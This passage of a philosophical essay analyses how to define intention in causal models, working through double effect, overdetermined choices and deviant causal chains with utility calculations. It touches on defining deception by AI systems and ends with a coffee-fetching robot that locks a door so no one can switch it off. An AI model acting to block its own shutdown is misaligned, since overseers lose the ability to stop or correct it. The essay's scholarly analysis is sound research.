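Delaney uses closeness without trying to define it. He argues that when two effects feel close enough, a rational agent who intends one must intend the other. In one version of this principle, Johnston's bomber has a single complex intention to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians. In the other, which Delaney prefers, the bomber has a second intention to kill them, as an unwelcome end in itself. Delaney admits that both versions sound strange, because in the first, part of the means is useless, and in the second, the bomber has an end that he doesn't want.

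Delaney also warns against *backsolving*, which is deciding first whether an action was permissible and then classifying its effects to match. A modeller who chooses variables this way will always get the expected verdict. The warning is important because Delaney's own account relies on judgment and gives no rule for when to merge. He says that no one, to his knowledge, has turned felt closeness into a precise standard, which is why he endorses closeness only with reservations.

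Some of Delaney's cases involve a kind of closeness that merging does not explain. Suppose a pilot's guidance system finds a hidden weapons store by tracking the body heat of nearby civilians. Delaney thinks the pilot has made them targets and so intends to kill them. The pilot does use the civilians' presence, but his decision did not bring it about. The guarantee test applies only to outcomes of the decision, so it cannot detect this use.

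### Accepting the strict verdict

Another option is to keep the variables separate and accept the resulting verdicts about intention. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) limits intention to the agent's *proposal for action*, which contains the end and the means the agent considers necessary for it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades intends to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body, but he does not intend to die, even if his death is almost certain. The guarantee test gives the same result if "absorbs the shrapnel" and "dies" are separate variables, because his death alone would not protect anyone.

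This gives a clear rule, which is to divide outcomes as finely as the agent's plan allows. But the rule also applies to people we are less inclined to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's observation that if somebody *shoved* the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended to harm him. Yet the shover needs exactly what the soldier needed, a body between the grenade and the others. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would allow that this person may intend only to incapacitate the attacker.

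A defender can reply that the shover and the terror bomber do something terrible whatever they intended. Moschella holds that people are responsible for foreseen side effects too, and that accepting a side effect can be wrong if it is out of proportion to the good. That reply protects the moral verdict by making it depend less on intention, but it remains just as unnatural to say that the shover never intended to harm the soldier.

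Markoč suggests that a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy need not intend the damage to the patient's organs, even if the damage is what kills the cancer cells. Under the guarantee test, the doctor does intend the damage in that case, as a means, because if it were certain to occur anyway, the cancer cells would die without the treatment. This result matches Anscombe's view. Markoč quotes her as calling it nonsense to deny that one intends the means one has chosen.

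### Asking about involvement instead of harm

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by distinguishing *direct agency*, in which people are harmed because the agent deliberately involved them in something that served the agent's purpose, from *indirect agency*, in which the agent had no such use for them or the use did not contribute to their harm. Terror Bomber needs the children to be in the explosion, and the explosion kills them, so his agency is direct whether or not he needs them to stay dead. Strategic Bomber's agency is indirect because he has no use for the children.

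With Quinn's distinction, the assessor does not have to choose between modelling the hit and the death as one variable or two. On the looped track, the agent needs the trolley to hit the man, and the hit kills him, so this is direct agency in either model. However, the distinction does not answer the original question of whether the agent intended the man's death.

The choice of variables also matters when deciding what an agent involved people in. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) describe Jack, who wants to be alone with Mary in the library. He lures Sam away with a story about music at a coffeehouse, foreseeing that drunk drivers racing nearby will hit Sam's car and kill him. Sam's drive serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death, so Quinn has to call this direct agency. Fischer and colleagues think that Jack's motives are structured like Strategic Bomber's,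 because Sam's death is of no use to Jack.

Quinn could reply that only the precise aspect of Sam's involvement that helped Jack should count. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, and it did not kill Sam. But by the same standard, Terror Bomber benefited from people seeming dead, which did not kill them either. Terror Bomber's agency would then be indirect, the result Quinn set out to avoid. In effect, Quinn has to decide whether "Sam leaves the library" and "Sam drives to the coffeehouse" are one variable or two.

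Fischer and colleagues also imagine a bomber whose final approach to a city creates an optical illusion that convinces enemy leaders the city has been destroyed. Once the approach begins, the bombs drop automatically. The civilians play no part in the illusion, so Quinn's account classifies this as indirect agency. Fitzpatrick adds a bomber who plans to frighten the enemy government by destroying a city that he believes is secretly empty. At the last minute he learns that the residents have come back, and he bombs it anyway. His plan doesn't require them to be there either, and Fitzpatrick concludes that Quinn would need a notion of closeness to condemn him as a terror bomber.

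### Doing without a criterion

Stuchlik (2021) argues in *The Closeness Problem* that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty and that the doctrine of double effect needs no criterion of closeness. By contrast, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys versions of the objection, combines two of them into a dilemma, and argues that nobody has solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds that no clear resolution has emerged.

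Even if Stuchlik is right about the doctrine, anyone building a causal model needs a criterion, because a model must have a definite list of variables. In many cases the choice of rule makes no difference. The munitions plant and the school next door are separate for Fitzpatrick, because destroying one only causes the destruction of the other. They are also separate on Bennett's later rule, because we can imagine more accurate bombs, and in the mind of a pilot who has worried about the children. The choice does matter for the looped track if the man will die on impact, because Fitzpatrick's rule then makes his death intended and the strict rule makes it a side effect. An assessor who reports either verdict should therefore also report which variables produced it.

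## When several reasons or causes would each have been enough

Bob burned his garage only for the money, so guaranteeing him the money removed his motive. But many people act for several reasons, and if we guarantee them one outcome, the others may still be reason enough to go ahead. A choice is *overdetermined* when each of several reasons would have been enough alone.

### Testing outcomes as a set

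Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis (not the nervous driver), who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis, while going to prison is worth −200. If Louis puts the chance of prison at 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would do nothing, because that would be worth 100. He would still plant the bomb if only Sibella were sure to die, because doing nothing would then be worth 0. Louis therefore intended to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

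Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and that each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. With Rufus's death guaranteed, doing nothing is worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. With her death guaranteed, he would plant it to kill Rufus. If we test one outcome at a time, we must conclude that he intended neither death. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates Ward and colleagues' definition in practical terms, using only the test of whether the agent would have chosen differently if one outcome were guaranteed. Taken literally, this test implies that Louis did not intend to kill anyone.

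The repair is to guarantee outcomes as a set. If both deaths were sure to happen, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 80, so the set containing both deaths passes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes, meaning that no smaller part of the set passes. Without the minimality requirement, Sibella's death would count as intended in the first version of the story, because the set of both deaths also passes there. But it passes only because it contains Rufus's death, which passes alone, so the set is not minimal. It is minimal in the second version, where Louis needs both guarantees before he will stay at home.

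Ashton gives the owner of the bombed plane a second insurance policy. If each policy pays 100, bombing is worth 200 − 10 = 190, while shopping is worth 1, or 101 if one payout is guaranteed. Bombing is the better choice either way, so neither payout alone counts as intended. Ashton's more exact version of the 2015 definition, which checks one variable at a time, has the even stranger result that the owner meant to blow up the plane but had no further purpose in doing so. The owner would go shopping if the plane could not explode, so the explosion counts as intended although neither payout does. The original wording by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoids this problem because it removes sets of variables. If both payouts are removed, bombing is worth −10, so the owner would go shopping.

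Ashton also suggests simplifying the model by grouping events that have identical causes and utilities of the same sign. The two payouts would become one variable, which satisfies the definition. But grouping can count unintended outcomes as intended. Suppose the second policy covered only some luggage and was worth 0.5. The owner would hardly have bombed the plane for it, and the minimality condition correctly leaves it out, but a grouped variable would include it along with the main payout.

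An overdetermined choice can also include a harm that the agent regrets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner change the ordinary trolley case so that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. Suppose again that each death lowers the agent's utility by 1 and pulling the lever lowers it by 0.1. Pulling has a utility of −1.1, because only the man dies, and not pulling has a utility of −15, because the five and the ten die. Not pulling would still be worse than pulling if only the man's death were guaranteed (−6) or if only the survival of the five were guaranteed (−10). It would be better if both were guaranteed (−1). The agent therefore intended both to save the five and to kill the man, although in the ordinary case the man's death was a side effect.

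### How many guarantees it takes

Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the newsletter is worth nothing. The table shows what happens at three costs of donating.

| Cost of donating | Donating | Keeping the money, with one / two / three benefits guaranteed | Guarantees needed |
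|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 / 4 / 6 | One |
| 3 | 3 | 2 / 4 / 6 | Two |
| 1 | 5 | 2 / 4 / 6 | Three |

A set of guaranteed benefits passes when the remaining benefits are worth no more than the cost. To see why, let *B* be the total value of the benefits, *c* the cost, and *G* the value of the benefits we guarantee. Donating is worth *B* − *c* and keeping the money is worth *G*, so the set passes if *G* ≥ *B* − *c*, which is the same as *B* − *G* ≤ *c*.

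All three benefits count as intended at every cost, because each belongs to some minimal set. The newsletter never counts as intended, because any set that passes the test with it would also pass without it.

The more the donation costs, the fewer benefits we have to guarantee to stop Alice from donating. At a cost of 5, she donates only if she needs to secure all three benefits, so guaranteeing any one of them is enough to stop her. At a cost of 1, any benefit would justify the donation, so we have to guarantee all three. The simple test fails when Alice could do without a benefit, as at a cost of 3, where any two would have been enough. Ward and colleagues introduce sets by saying that any one reason alone may be insufficient for an agent to act, but that is also true at a cost of 5, where the simple test works.

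Whether a small benefit counts as intended can depend on the exact cost. When values add up, a benefit counts as intended if some combination of the other benefits would justify the cost with it but not without it. Suppose the charity also sends Alice a tote bag worth 0.5. If donating costs her 5, the bag can never make the difference, because two main benefits and the bag come to only 4.5, while three main benefits come to 6 without it. If donating costs her 4.2, it can, because two main benefits come to 4 and the bag raises this to 4.5. So by this definition, Alice intended to get the bag if the cost was 4.2 but not if it was 5, though it is hard to believe that her purposes changed with the price.

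Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it raises a deeper problem for the definition. Suppose the donation costs 1, and Alice says she gave only to help people, not for the tax deduction. On Davidson's account this could be true, because the deduction may not have helped cause her decision. The definition still counts the deduction as intended, because it uses only her beliefs and utilities, so two donors who share those must have the same intentions. A defender could reply that a benefit that never moves Alice should have no weight in her utility function. But perhaps the deduction would have moved her if the other benefits had been absent, even though it didn't this time, and the definition can't represent that.

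### Benefits that depend on each other

Because Alice's utilities add up, the removal and guarantee tests agree about her sets of benefits except in exact ties, as they did about the plane owner's single outcomes. The two tests can give different minimal sets when the value of one outcome depends on another. Suppose you walk to a shop for a torch and batteries, which are worth 10 together and nothing apart, and the walk itself is worth −1. Going is worth 9, and staying at home is worth 0. Without the torch, going would be worth −1, so under the removal test the torch is a minimal set by itself, and so are the batteries. The guarantee test needs both items in the set, because if you were guaranteed only one of them, staying at home would still be worth 0 and you would still go.

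The pattern reverses if the shop is instead giving away an umbrella and a raincoat, and either would keep you as dry as both. Removing the umbrella changes nothing, because you would still go for the raincoat. Guaranteeing the umbrella makes staying at home worth 10, so the umbrella passes on its own.

Both tests count all four items as intended, but the choice of test matters to an assessor who can fix only one outcome at a time, as Ward and colleagues do with trained systems. That assessor would miss the torch with the guarantee test and the umbrella with the removal test, so there is a reason to run both. The results still need interpreting, because the tests can also give contradictory results, as they did for the friends who helped clean up after a party.

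### The student who wants the grades and the job

Considering sets of outcomes does not help when one outcome an agent wants causes another. In an example Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades and the job they would bring. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility, and studying subtracts 1. If the grades were guaranteed, she would stop studying because the job would follow from them, so no minimal set contains the job.

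Whether she counts as intending to get the job depends on how much she values the grades for themselves. If she values them only as a way to get the job, studying is worth 9, and guaranteeing the job makes not studying worth 10, so she intended to get the job. If the grades are worth 2 in themselves, studying is worth 11. Guaranteeing the job alone no longer makes not studying the better choice, and the job no longer counts as intended, even though she wants it as much as before and has only come to value good grades as well.

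The 2024 definition has the same problem. If studying is certain to bring both results, there is only one setting, so guaranteeing an outcome in chosen settings is the same as guaranteeing it outright. The calculation is therefore the same as before, so the grades pass the test on their own and the job again belongs to no minimal set.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fixed this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment and assigning the value of the grades to it. The calculation requires very little psychology, even though the variable describes a feeling. It needs only a variable that the grades cause, that is assigned their value, and that does not itself lead to the job. We can then guarantee what she likes about the grades without also guaranteeing the job.

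The 2024 definition can do this without an invented feeling. A structural causal influence model may contain several utility variables, and Ward and colleagues allow the guaranteed set to include any variable in the model. Suppose one utility variable records the value of the grades in themselves and another records the value of the job. Guaranteeing both the first variable at 10 and the job makes not studying worth 20. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the job counts as intended. If the model instead combines everything into a single utility variable, guaranteeing that variable is enough alone, and the job doesn't count as intended.

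Assessors might add variables only where they dislike the verdict. They can avoid this by always giving a separate variable to each thing the agent values for its own sake. The rule about remaining benefits then applies to those variables, and a side effect that the agent doesn't care about still cannot enter a minimal set. This approach requires values that can be separated, which the torch and the batteries do not have.

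### An assassin with a backup

An outcome can have a backup cause that would have been enough to produce it, just as a choice can have a backup reason. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, discusses Christopher Hitchcock's example of a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee does not. The trainee is clearly the actual cause of the death, although the victim would have died anyway.

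Suppose an assassin gains 10 units of utility from a victim's death and loses 1 by shooting. If the assassin does not shoot, a backup will fire half the time, and neither misses. The assassin does not know whether the backup would fire. The table shows the assassin's utility in each of the two settings.

| | Backup would fire | Backup would fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 9 | 9 | 9 |
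| Hold fire | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold fire, death guaranteed only where the backup would fire | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold fire, death guaranteed only where the backup would fail | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hold fire, death guaranteed in both settings | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the 2018 definition, the assassin intends the death whether or not the backup would have fired. If the death were guaranteed in both settings, holding fire would be worth 10, compared with 9 for shooting, and shooting can only result in death. The 2024 definition also requires the set of settings to be minimal. Guaranteeing the death only in the setting where the backup would fail is enough to make holding fire better, so the other setting is excluded. Under this definition, if the backup was in fact ready to fire, the assassin did not intentionally cause the death, even though he shot the victim.

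The assassin was nevertheless an actual cause of the death. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, we can hold fixed that the backup did not fire, and then the victim lives without the assassin's shot. The 2024 definition does not hold this fixed. It uses the but-for test, counting the death only in the setting where the victim would have survived if the assassin had not fired. The 2024 paper's theorem requires only actual causation, so the definition is stricter than the theorem suggests, except in unusual cases like Ann's white furniture, where two guarantees interact.

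Adding a variable for whether the assassin's own bullet hits the victim, as Halpern's treatment of the rocks might suggest, does not change the verdict. The hit depends on his shot in both settings, so it passes the but-for test in both. But where the backup would have fired, guaranteeing the hit gives the assassin only a death he was going to get anyway, and holding fire is still worth 5 overall.

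The result would change if a client paid the assassin a fee, worth 5, only when his own bullet killed the victim. Shooting would then be worth 14. If his bullet were guaranteed to hit only in the setting where the backup would fail, holding fire would be worth (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5, which is less than shooting. If the hit were guaranteed in both settings, holding fire would be worth 15, which is more. He would therefore intentionally cause his bullet to hit the victim in both settings. The definition thus identifies the settings in which an outcome gave the agent a reason to act. The unpaid assassin shot only because the backup might fail.

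### Whether the stricter condition is a flaw

We need this strictness to reach some of the verdicts we want. The video recommender did not intend the hours of video that played to sleeping viewers, because those hours would have been the same whatever it showed. If the definition left out what would have happened anyway, we would have to count those hours as intended.

The strictness is much less attractive when two people are both trying to kill. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Suppose each thought there was a 50% chance that the other would fire. The figures for each are then the same as for the assassin with a backup, and by the 2024 definition each intentionally causes the death only if the other does not fire. Since both fired, neither assassin intentionally caused the death.

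Beckers objects to a similar result about moral responsibility. In a firing squad of ten, each soldier may believe that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. If responsibility required raising the probability of the death, none of them would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under his proposal, an agent is also responsible for causing an outcome if he could have made himself less likely to cause it without making the outcome more likely. The example is a good reason not to make responsibility depend on the but-for test, but a weaker reason not to use the test for intention. A soldier who wanted only the prisoner's death, and was certain it would happen anyway, had no need to shoot. If he still shot, he probably had some other reason, such as obeying an order.

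The two assassins, though, wanted only to kill. If we leave out the actual setting, we can correctly say that each shot in order to kill, because each thought the victim might otherwise live. We should not read "did not intentionally cause" as "did not mean to". The same caution applies to definitions of deception that use this account of intent, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* does. If a system tells people a falsehood, and an advertisement would have misled half of them anyway, the condition on intent may fail for that half even though the system told everyone the same thing for the same purpose.

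We could also combine the two ideas and say that an agent intentionally caused an outcome if the agent acted for the sake of that outcome in at least one setting, and the decision was an actual cause of it in the setting that occurred. This gives the natural answer for the assassin with a backup. But with the simultaneous bullets, Halpern's definition counts only the two shots together as a cause, so each shot is just *part* of a cause.

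A test that counts parts of causes can also count actions that seem irrelevant to the outcome. Beckers adapts an example in which A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots and kills a prisoner only because B did not. Under Halpern's definition, A's loading of the gun is part of a cause of the death. If A loaded it to have the prisoner killed, the combined test implies that A intentionally caused the death, even though nobody fired that gun. Beckers instead requires, roughly, that a cause be a necessary member of a set of actual facts that were together sufficient for the outcome. Each assassin's bullet meets this requirement because it was sufficient alone. A's loading of the gun does not, because the loaded gun would have been sufficient only if B had fired it.

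Even under this definition, addictive content would count as a cause of the hours that played to sleeping viewers. In Ward and colleagues' model, the content and falling asleep are each sufficient for watching, so they have the same roles as the two bullets. To exclude the content as a cause of those hours, we need to add a variable for whether it held the viewer's attention, which it could do only while they were awake.

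## When the outcome comes about by luck or by the wrong route

In most of the examples so far, agents who got what they wanted got it roughly as they expected. But suppose an inexperienced gunman shoots at a man and misses, and the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired to kill him, and firing did cause his death, but most people would still hesitate to say that the gunman killed him intentionally.

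Philosophers call this sequence a *deviant causal chain*. The agent's beliefs and desires cause the outcome the agent wants, but by the wrong route. Such chains are a problem for any theory, like Davidson's, that defines intentional action by its causes. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, credits the pig example to Daniel Bennett and discusses two other standard examples. One is Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. He knows that he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The other is Roderick Chisholm's example of Louis, a nervous driver who is on his way to kill his uncle and runs over a pedestrian without knowing that it is the uncle.

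### Before the movement and after it

The philosopher John Bishop calls the climber's case *basic deviance*, because the causal chain goes wrong between the climber's state of mind and his movement. The climber never chose to loosen his grip, so he did nothing intentionally. Bishop calls the gunman's case *nonbasic deviance*, because the chain goes wrong later, between the gunman's movement and its result. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally but did not startle the pigs intentionally.

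The two kinds of case differ in whether the chain goes wrong before or after the agent acts, not in whether it goes wrong inside or outside his body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted, so his case is the same kind as the gunman's.

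Louis's nerves made him lose control of the car, just as the climber's nerves made him lose his grip. Louis also did not know who the pedestrian was.

### The climber and the nephew

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber did not intend to let go, because he had no alternative left at the moment he did. They add that this is true even if he would have let go deliberately at the same moment had he stayed calm.

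The verdict is right, but it depends on which options the modeller includes. Suppose that being rid of the weight is worth 8 to the climber. If the model includes both "hold on" and "let go", letting go has the higher expected utility, and the definition counts it as intended. To leave out "hold on", the modeller must already know that the climber had lost control. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that whether someone with a gun to his head intended his action also depends on whether the model includes refusing as an option.

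The 2024 definition can reach the verdict with both options in the model, as long as the model also includes the climber's nerves. Suppose he has decided to let go, but there is a 10% chance that his nerves will fail first and open his hand whatever he decides. Letting go is worth 8, and holding on is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If we guarantee the other man's fall only in the setting where the climber's nerves don't fail, holding on is also worth 8, as much as letting go. The definition therefore excludes the setting where his nerves fail, and he does not intentionally cause the fall in that setting.

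This works only because his hand would have opened whatever he decided. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, retells a case from Al Mele in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. If he had decided against it, the glass would have stayed upright. The definition is applied to the philosopher's own model, in which he expects to move his hand normally, so it counts him as intentionally causing the glass to fall. It correctly identifies his goal, but it cannot distinguish the shaking from the movement he expected.

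In Louis's case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the agent's beliefs instead of his lack of alternatives. Suppose Louis values his uncle's death at 100 and a stranger's at −50, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that any given pedestrian is his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian then has an expected value of 0.1 − 49.95 = −49.85, while not hitting him has a value of 0. Hitting him was not worth choosing, so Louis did not intend it.

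That argument depends on Louis caring about strangers. If a stranger's death were worth 0 to him, hitting the pedestrian would be worth 0.1 and would count as intended under the definition, even though he had lost control of the car. In that case, it would be better to say, as with the climber, that he had no alternative left.

According to Ward and colleagues, Louis did not intentionally cause his uncle's death by hitting the pedestrian, because in Louis's own model hitting the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle. This answer does not depend on his feelings about strangers.

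Both answers come from testing the collision. If we test the whole drive instead, Louis is in the same position as the gunman, because he set out in order to kill his uncle and the drive did kill his uncle.

### The gunman and the pigs

Suppose that the man's death has a utility of 100 for the gunman, that firing has a utility of −1, and that the gunman thinks he has a 30% chance of hitting and has not noticed the pigs. Firing then has an expected utility of 30 − 1 = 29, and not firing has 0. If the man were guaranteed to die in every case where the bullet would have killed him, even if the gunman did not fire, not firing would have an expected utility of 30, and the gunman would not fire. Under the 2018 definition, he therefore intended to bring about the man's death. His shot was also a but-for cause of the death. The pigs affect neither result, so the definition does not distinguish him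 from a gunman whose bullet hits.

The 2024 definition seems more promising, because it specifies *in which settings* he intentionally causes the death. In his model, those are the settings where the bullet hits. But his model has no setting in which the bullet misses and a stampede follows, and the definition has no rule for matching that event to a setting the model does have. If we match it to "the bullet misses", he did not intentionally cause the death, but if we match it to a setting in which the man dies, he did.

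Adding the pigs to his model does not help much. Suppose he had seen them and thought that a miss had a 1% chance of causing a fatal stampede. The model then has three settings: a hit (30%), a stampede (0.7%) and a harmless miss (69.3%). Firing is worth 30.7 − 1 = 29.7, where the 1 is the effort of firing. If the death is guaranteed only in the hit setting, not firing is worth 30, which is more than 29.7, so he does not intentionally cause the death by stampede. But if the effort subtracts only 0.5, firing is worth 30.2 and the guarantee must cover the stampede too, so he does intentionally cause that death. Whether he killed the man intentionally should not depend on such a small difference in effort.

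We could instead use separate variables for "killed by the bullet" and "killed by the pigs". The gunman then intended only to kill with the bullet, which he failed to do. This fits Keil's remark that the gunman wanted the victim's death but not *this* death. It also fits Ashton's requirement that agents foresee the results they intend, which is meant to exclude freakish results. The gunman could not have foreseen the trampling, but he did foresee the death, so whether he meets even this requirement depends on how we describe what happened.

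We can therefore use the definitions to determine what the gunman was aiming at, but to decide whether he killed intentionally, we also need a condition on how the death came about.

### Causation of the right kind

Davidson thought that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what that way was. According to Keil, Davidson believed that a full specification would amount to a strict law, under which certain mental states always produce a certain intentional action, and that no such laws exist.

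Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the details of the normal causal chain to neurophysiology. Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant chains does not exist in nature, just as a medicine's main effects differ from its side effects only in that we want them. Physiologists might still find something unusual in the climber's nerves, but they could not help with the gunman, whose brain and trigger finger worked perfectly.

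Myles Brand proposed allowing no gap between the mental event and the start of the bodily process. Keil objects that many ordinary intentional actions have such a gap. Brand's rule would also be hard to write into a causal model, because it would forbid any variable between the decision and the movement, and a more detailed model can usually add one. Bishop makes a similar point when he compares immediate causes to neighbouring points on a line.

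Markus Schlosser later proposed that the agent's reasons must cause the movement in virtue of their *content*. The climber's reasons acted through nervousness, which has no content. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, reports Torbjörn Tännsjö's objection that when you kick a ball, your leg makes many small movements that are not responses to the content of your wish to kick it. Schlosser's defenders can answer that the kick is intentional but those small movements are not. A modeller could require that the path from decision to movement include no contentless states, but someone would first have to label which variables have content.

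### Following the plan

Other repairs compare what happened with what the agent planned. Jerome Shaffer required the agent to bring about the means intentionally as well as the end. Mele and Paul Moser required, among other things, that the actual process not diverge significantly from the one the agent's evidence made likely. This is easy to express in a causal model by requiring each variable in the plan to take the value the plan gives it. The gunman's case fails this condition because he planned for the bullet to hit and it didn't.

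Di Nucci objects that this changes the example. The gunman may have intended simply to kill the man, and adding "by hitting him in the chest" gives him a different intention. The addition also leaves room for a new deviant case. Suppose the bullet hits the man's chest and a bullet-proof vest stops it, but the impact knocks him onto a sharp knife, which kills him. We could add that the bullet itself must kill him, but if we keep adding conditions, the plan soon becomes too detailed for anyone to have had in mind.

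Even when events match an agent's plan exactly, the agent may not have brought about the outcome intentionally. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows the exact path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it the rest of the way. Di Nucci holds that Ian did not kill Jen at all.

Requiring an outcome to come about as the agent planned can also be too strict. In Carl Ginet's example, a footballer's shot brushes the goalkeeper and still goes in. The player scored intentionally, although he did not plan the deflection. Keil explains that plans leave details open, as novels do. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. Similarly, the gunman's plan did not rule out a death caused by pigs, and he can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that.

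Keil uses a test from Christoph Lumer to separate small deviations from serious ones. A deviation is small if the agent would have acted in the same way had he known about it. We can compute this by giving the agent that information and finding the best policy again. The footballer would still have taken the shot, but the gunman might also still have fired. If he knew that the bullet would miss and the pigs would certainly kill the man, firing would be worth 100 − 1 = 99. If an agent cares only about the result, any route that leads to it passes Lumer's test.

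Christopher Peacocke and Bishop instead ask whether the agent's behaviour would have changed to match a different intention. We can extend this test to results by intervening on the decision and checking whether the result changes with it. If the gunman had aimed at someone else nearby, the pigs might well have trampled the same man, so the gunman fails the test. But if the superhero would have steered the bullet towards whomever Ian chose, Ian passes.

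### Guidance and skill

Di Nucci thinks the agent's lack of control explains all these cases. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea of *guidance*. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the wheel, but the car is under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene. The climber could not control his hand, and the gunman could not control the pigs.

John Searle requires an intention to remain effective throughout the action. Keil objects that nobody can control a bullet in flight. If guidance has to last until the result, even a marksman who hits his target does not kill intentionally. But the gunman had as much guidance as the marksman if it can end when the trigger is pulled.

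Guidance would be a natural condition to put on a causal model. We could intervene to push the car off course and see whether the driver's later decisions bring it back. This requires a model with several decisions, but the 2024 definition covers only one.

Skill avoids this problem because an agent can have it before acting. Shepherd's example is Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. Shepherd measures Frankie's control by imagining slightly different circumstances, such as the ball arriving slightly faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles being more tired. If his plan would rarely succeed across these cases, he had little control over the home run. In a causal model, we would keep the agent's policy fixed and calculate how often it succeeds over a chosen range of settings.

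Someone has to choose the range of variations. If the pigs are nearby in all of them, the gunman's shots will kill very reliably. Shepherd can exclude this case because he also requires behaviour to match the means in the agent's plan, so the skill condition works best together with the plan condition.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary judgments follow a similar pattern. Quillien and German (2021) propose in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* that people consider an outcome intentional to the extent that it causally depended on how much the agent wanted it. Quillien argues in *Luck and Intentional Action* that when success is left to chance, people see the agent's desire as only a weak cause and rate the outcome low on intentionality.

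### Long shots and failed attempts

A skill condition has an awkward consequence for the distant assassin whose bullet will probably miss. If the bullet hits, we might have to say that he did not kill intentionally, because he had hardly more control than Frankie. But he still fired with the intention of killing, because a low chance of success does not change the purpose of the shot.

Under the guarantee test, an assassin can intend a death even when the shot is unlikely to kill. Let *p* be the chance that the shot kills, *V* the value of the death to the assassin and *c* the disutility of firing. Firing is worth *pV* − *c*. If the death were guaranteed wherever the shot would have caused it, not firing would be worth *pV*, which is at least as much. With *p* = 0.01, *V* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, firing is worth 0.5 and not firing would be worth 1. A lower *p* reduces both values equally, so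 the comparison stays the same. With these values of *V* and *c*, firing is no longer worthwhile if *p* falls below 0.005, and an assassin who fires anyway either has some other reason or has made a mistake.

Some philosophers make intention depend on how likely the agent thinks success is. Di Nucci, citing constraints proposed by Paul Grice and Bratman, says that someone who thinks success unlikely does not intend it. On this view, a novice golfer's hole-in-one is neither intended nor intentional. That is reasonable if an intention is a plan, since the golfer should not make other plans that rely on getting a hole-in-one. But he can still aim at the hole and swing in order to get the ball in, just as the assassin fires in order to cause the death.

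Failed attempts are simpler, because the test uses only what the agent believed and wanted when acting. Ashton requires this of any definition of intent. His own definition has two versions, one for the moment of action and one for looking back, which differ only in tense. Later events do not change whether the agent intended a result, even if the result never occurs. An agent can even intend something impossible, as the plane's owner did with the fake bomb, and this is also the position in the English law of attempts.

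If the pigs had stayed calm, no one would have died, so the gunman would not have intentionally caused a death. But he would still have fired intending to kill.

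## Reading possible intentions off a causal graph: instrumental goals

All the tests so far have used probabilities and utilities. An assessor who doesn't know these may still know which variables affect which others, and that is enough to rule out some intentions. In Bob's graph, for example, no arrow leaves the variable for Alice's car, so he did not burn the garage in order to destroy the car, whatever the insurance was worth.

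The same reasoning helps to identify *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only as a means to something else.

### The coffee robot

Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It has to get beans, run an espresso machine and keep itself from being switched off before the coffee is ready. They conclude that the robot intends every necessary step, because if a step were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip causing it.

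They give no figures, so suppose that coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and that getting beans, running the machine and locking the kitchen door each subtract 1. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that someone will come to switch the robot off, and that a locked door would stop them. The full plan is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The table compares it with plans that leave out one step.

| Step left out | Value with nothing guaranteed | Outcome we guarantee | Value with the guarantee |
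|---|---|---|---|
| Getting beans | −2 | There are beans | 8 |
| Running the machine | −2 | The machine runs | 8 |
| Locking the door | 6 | The robot stays on | 8 |

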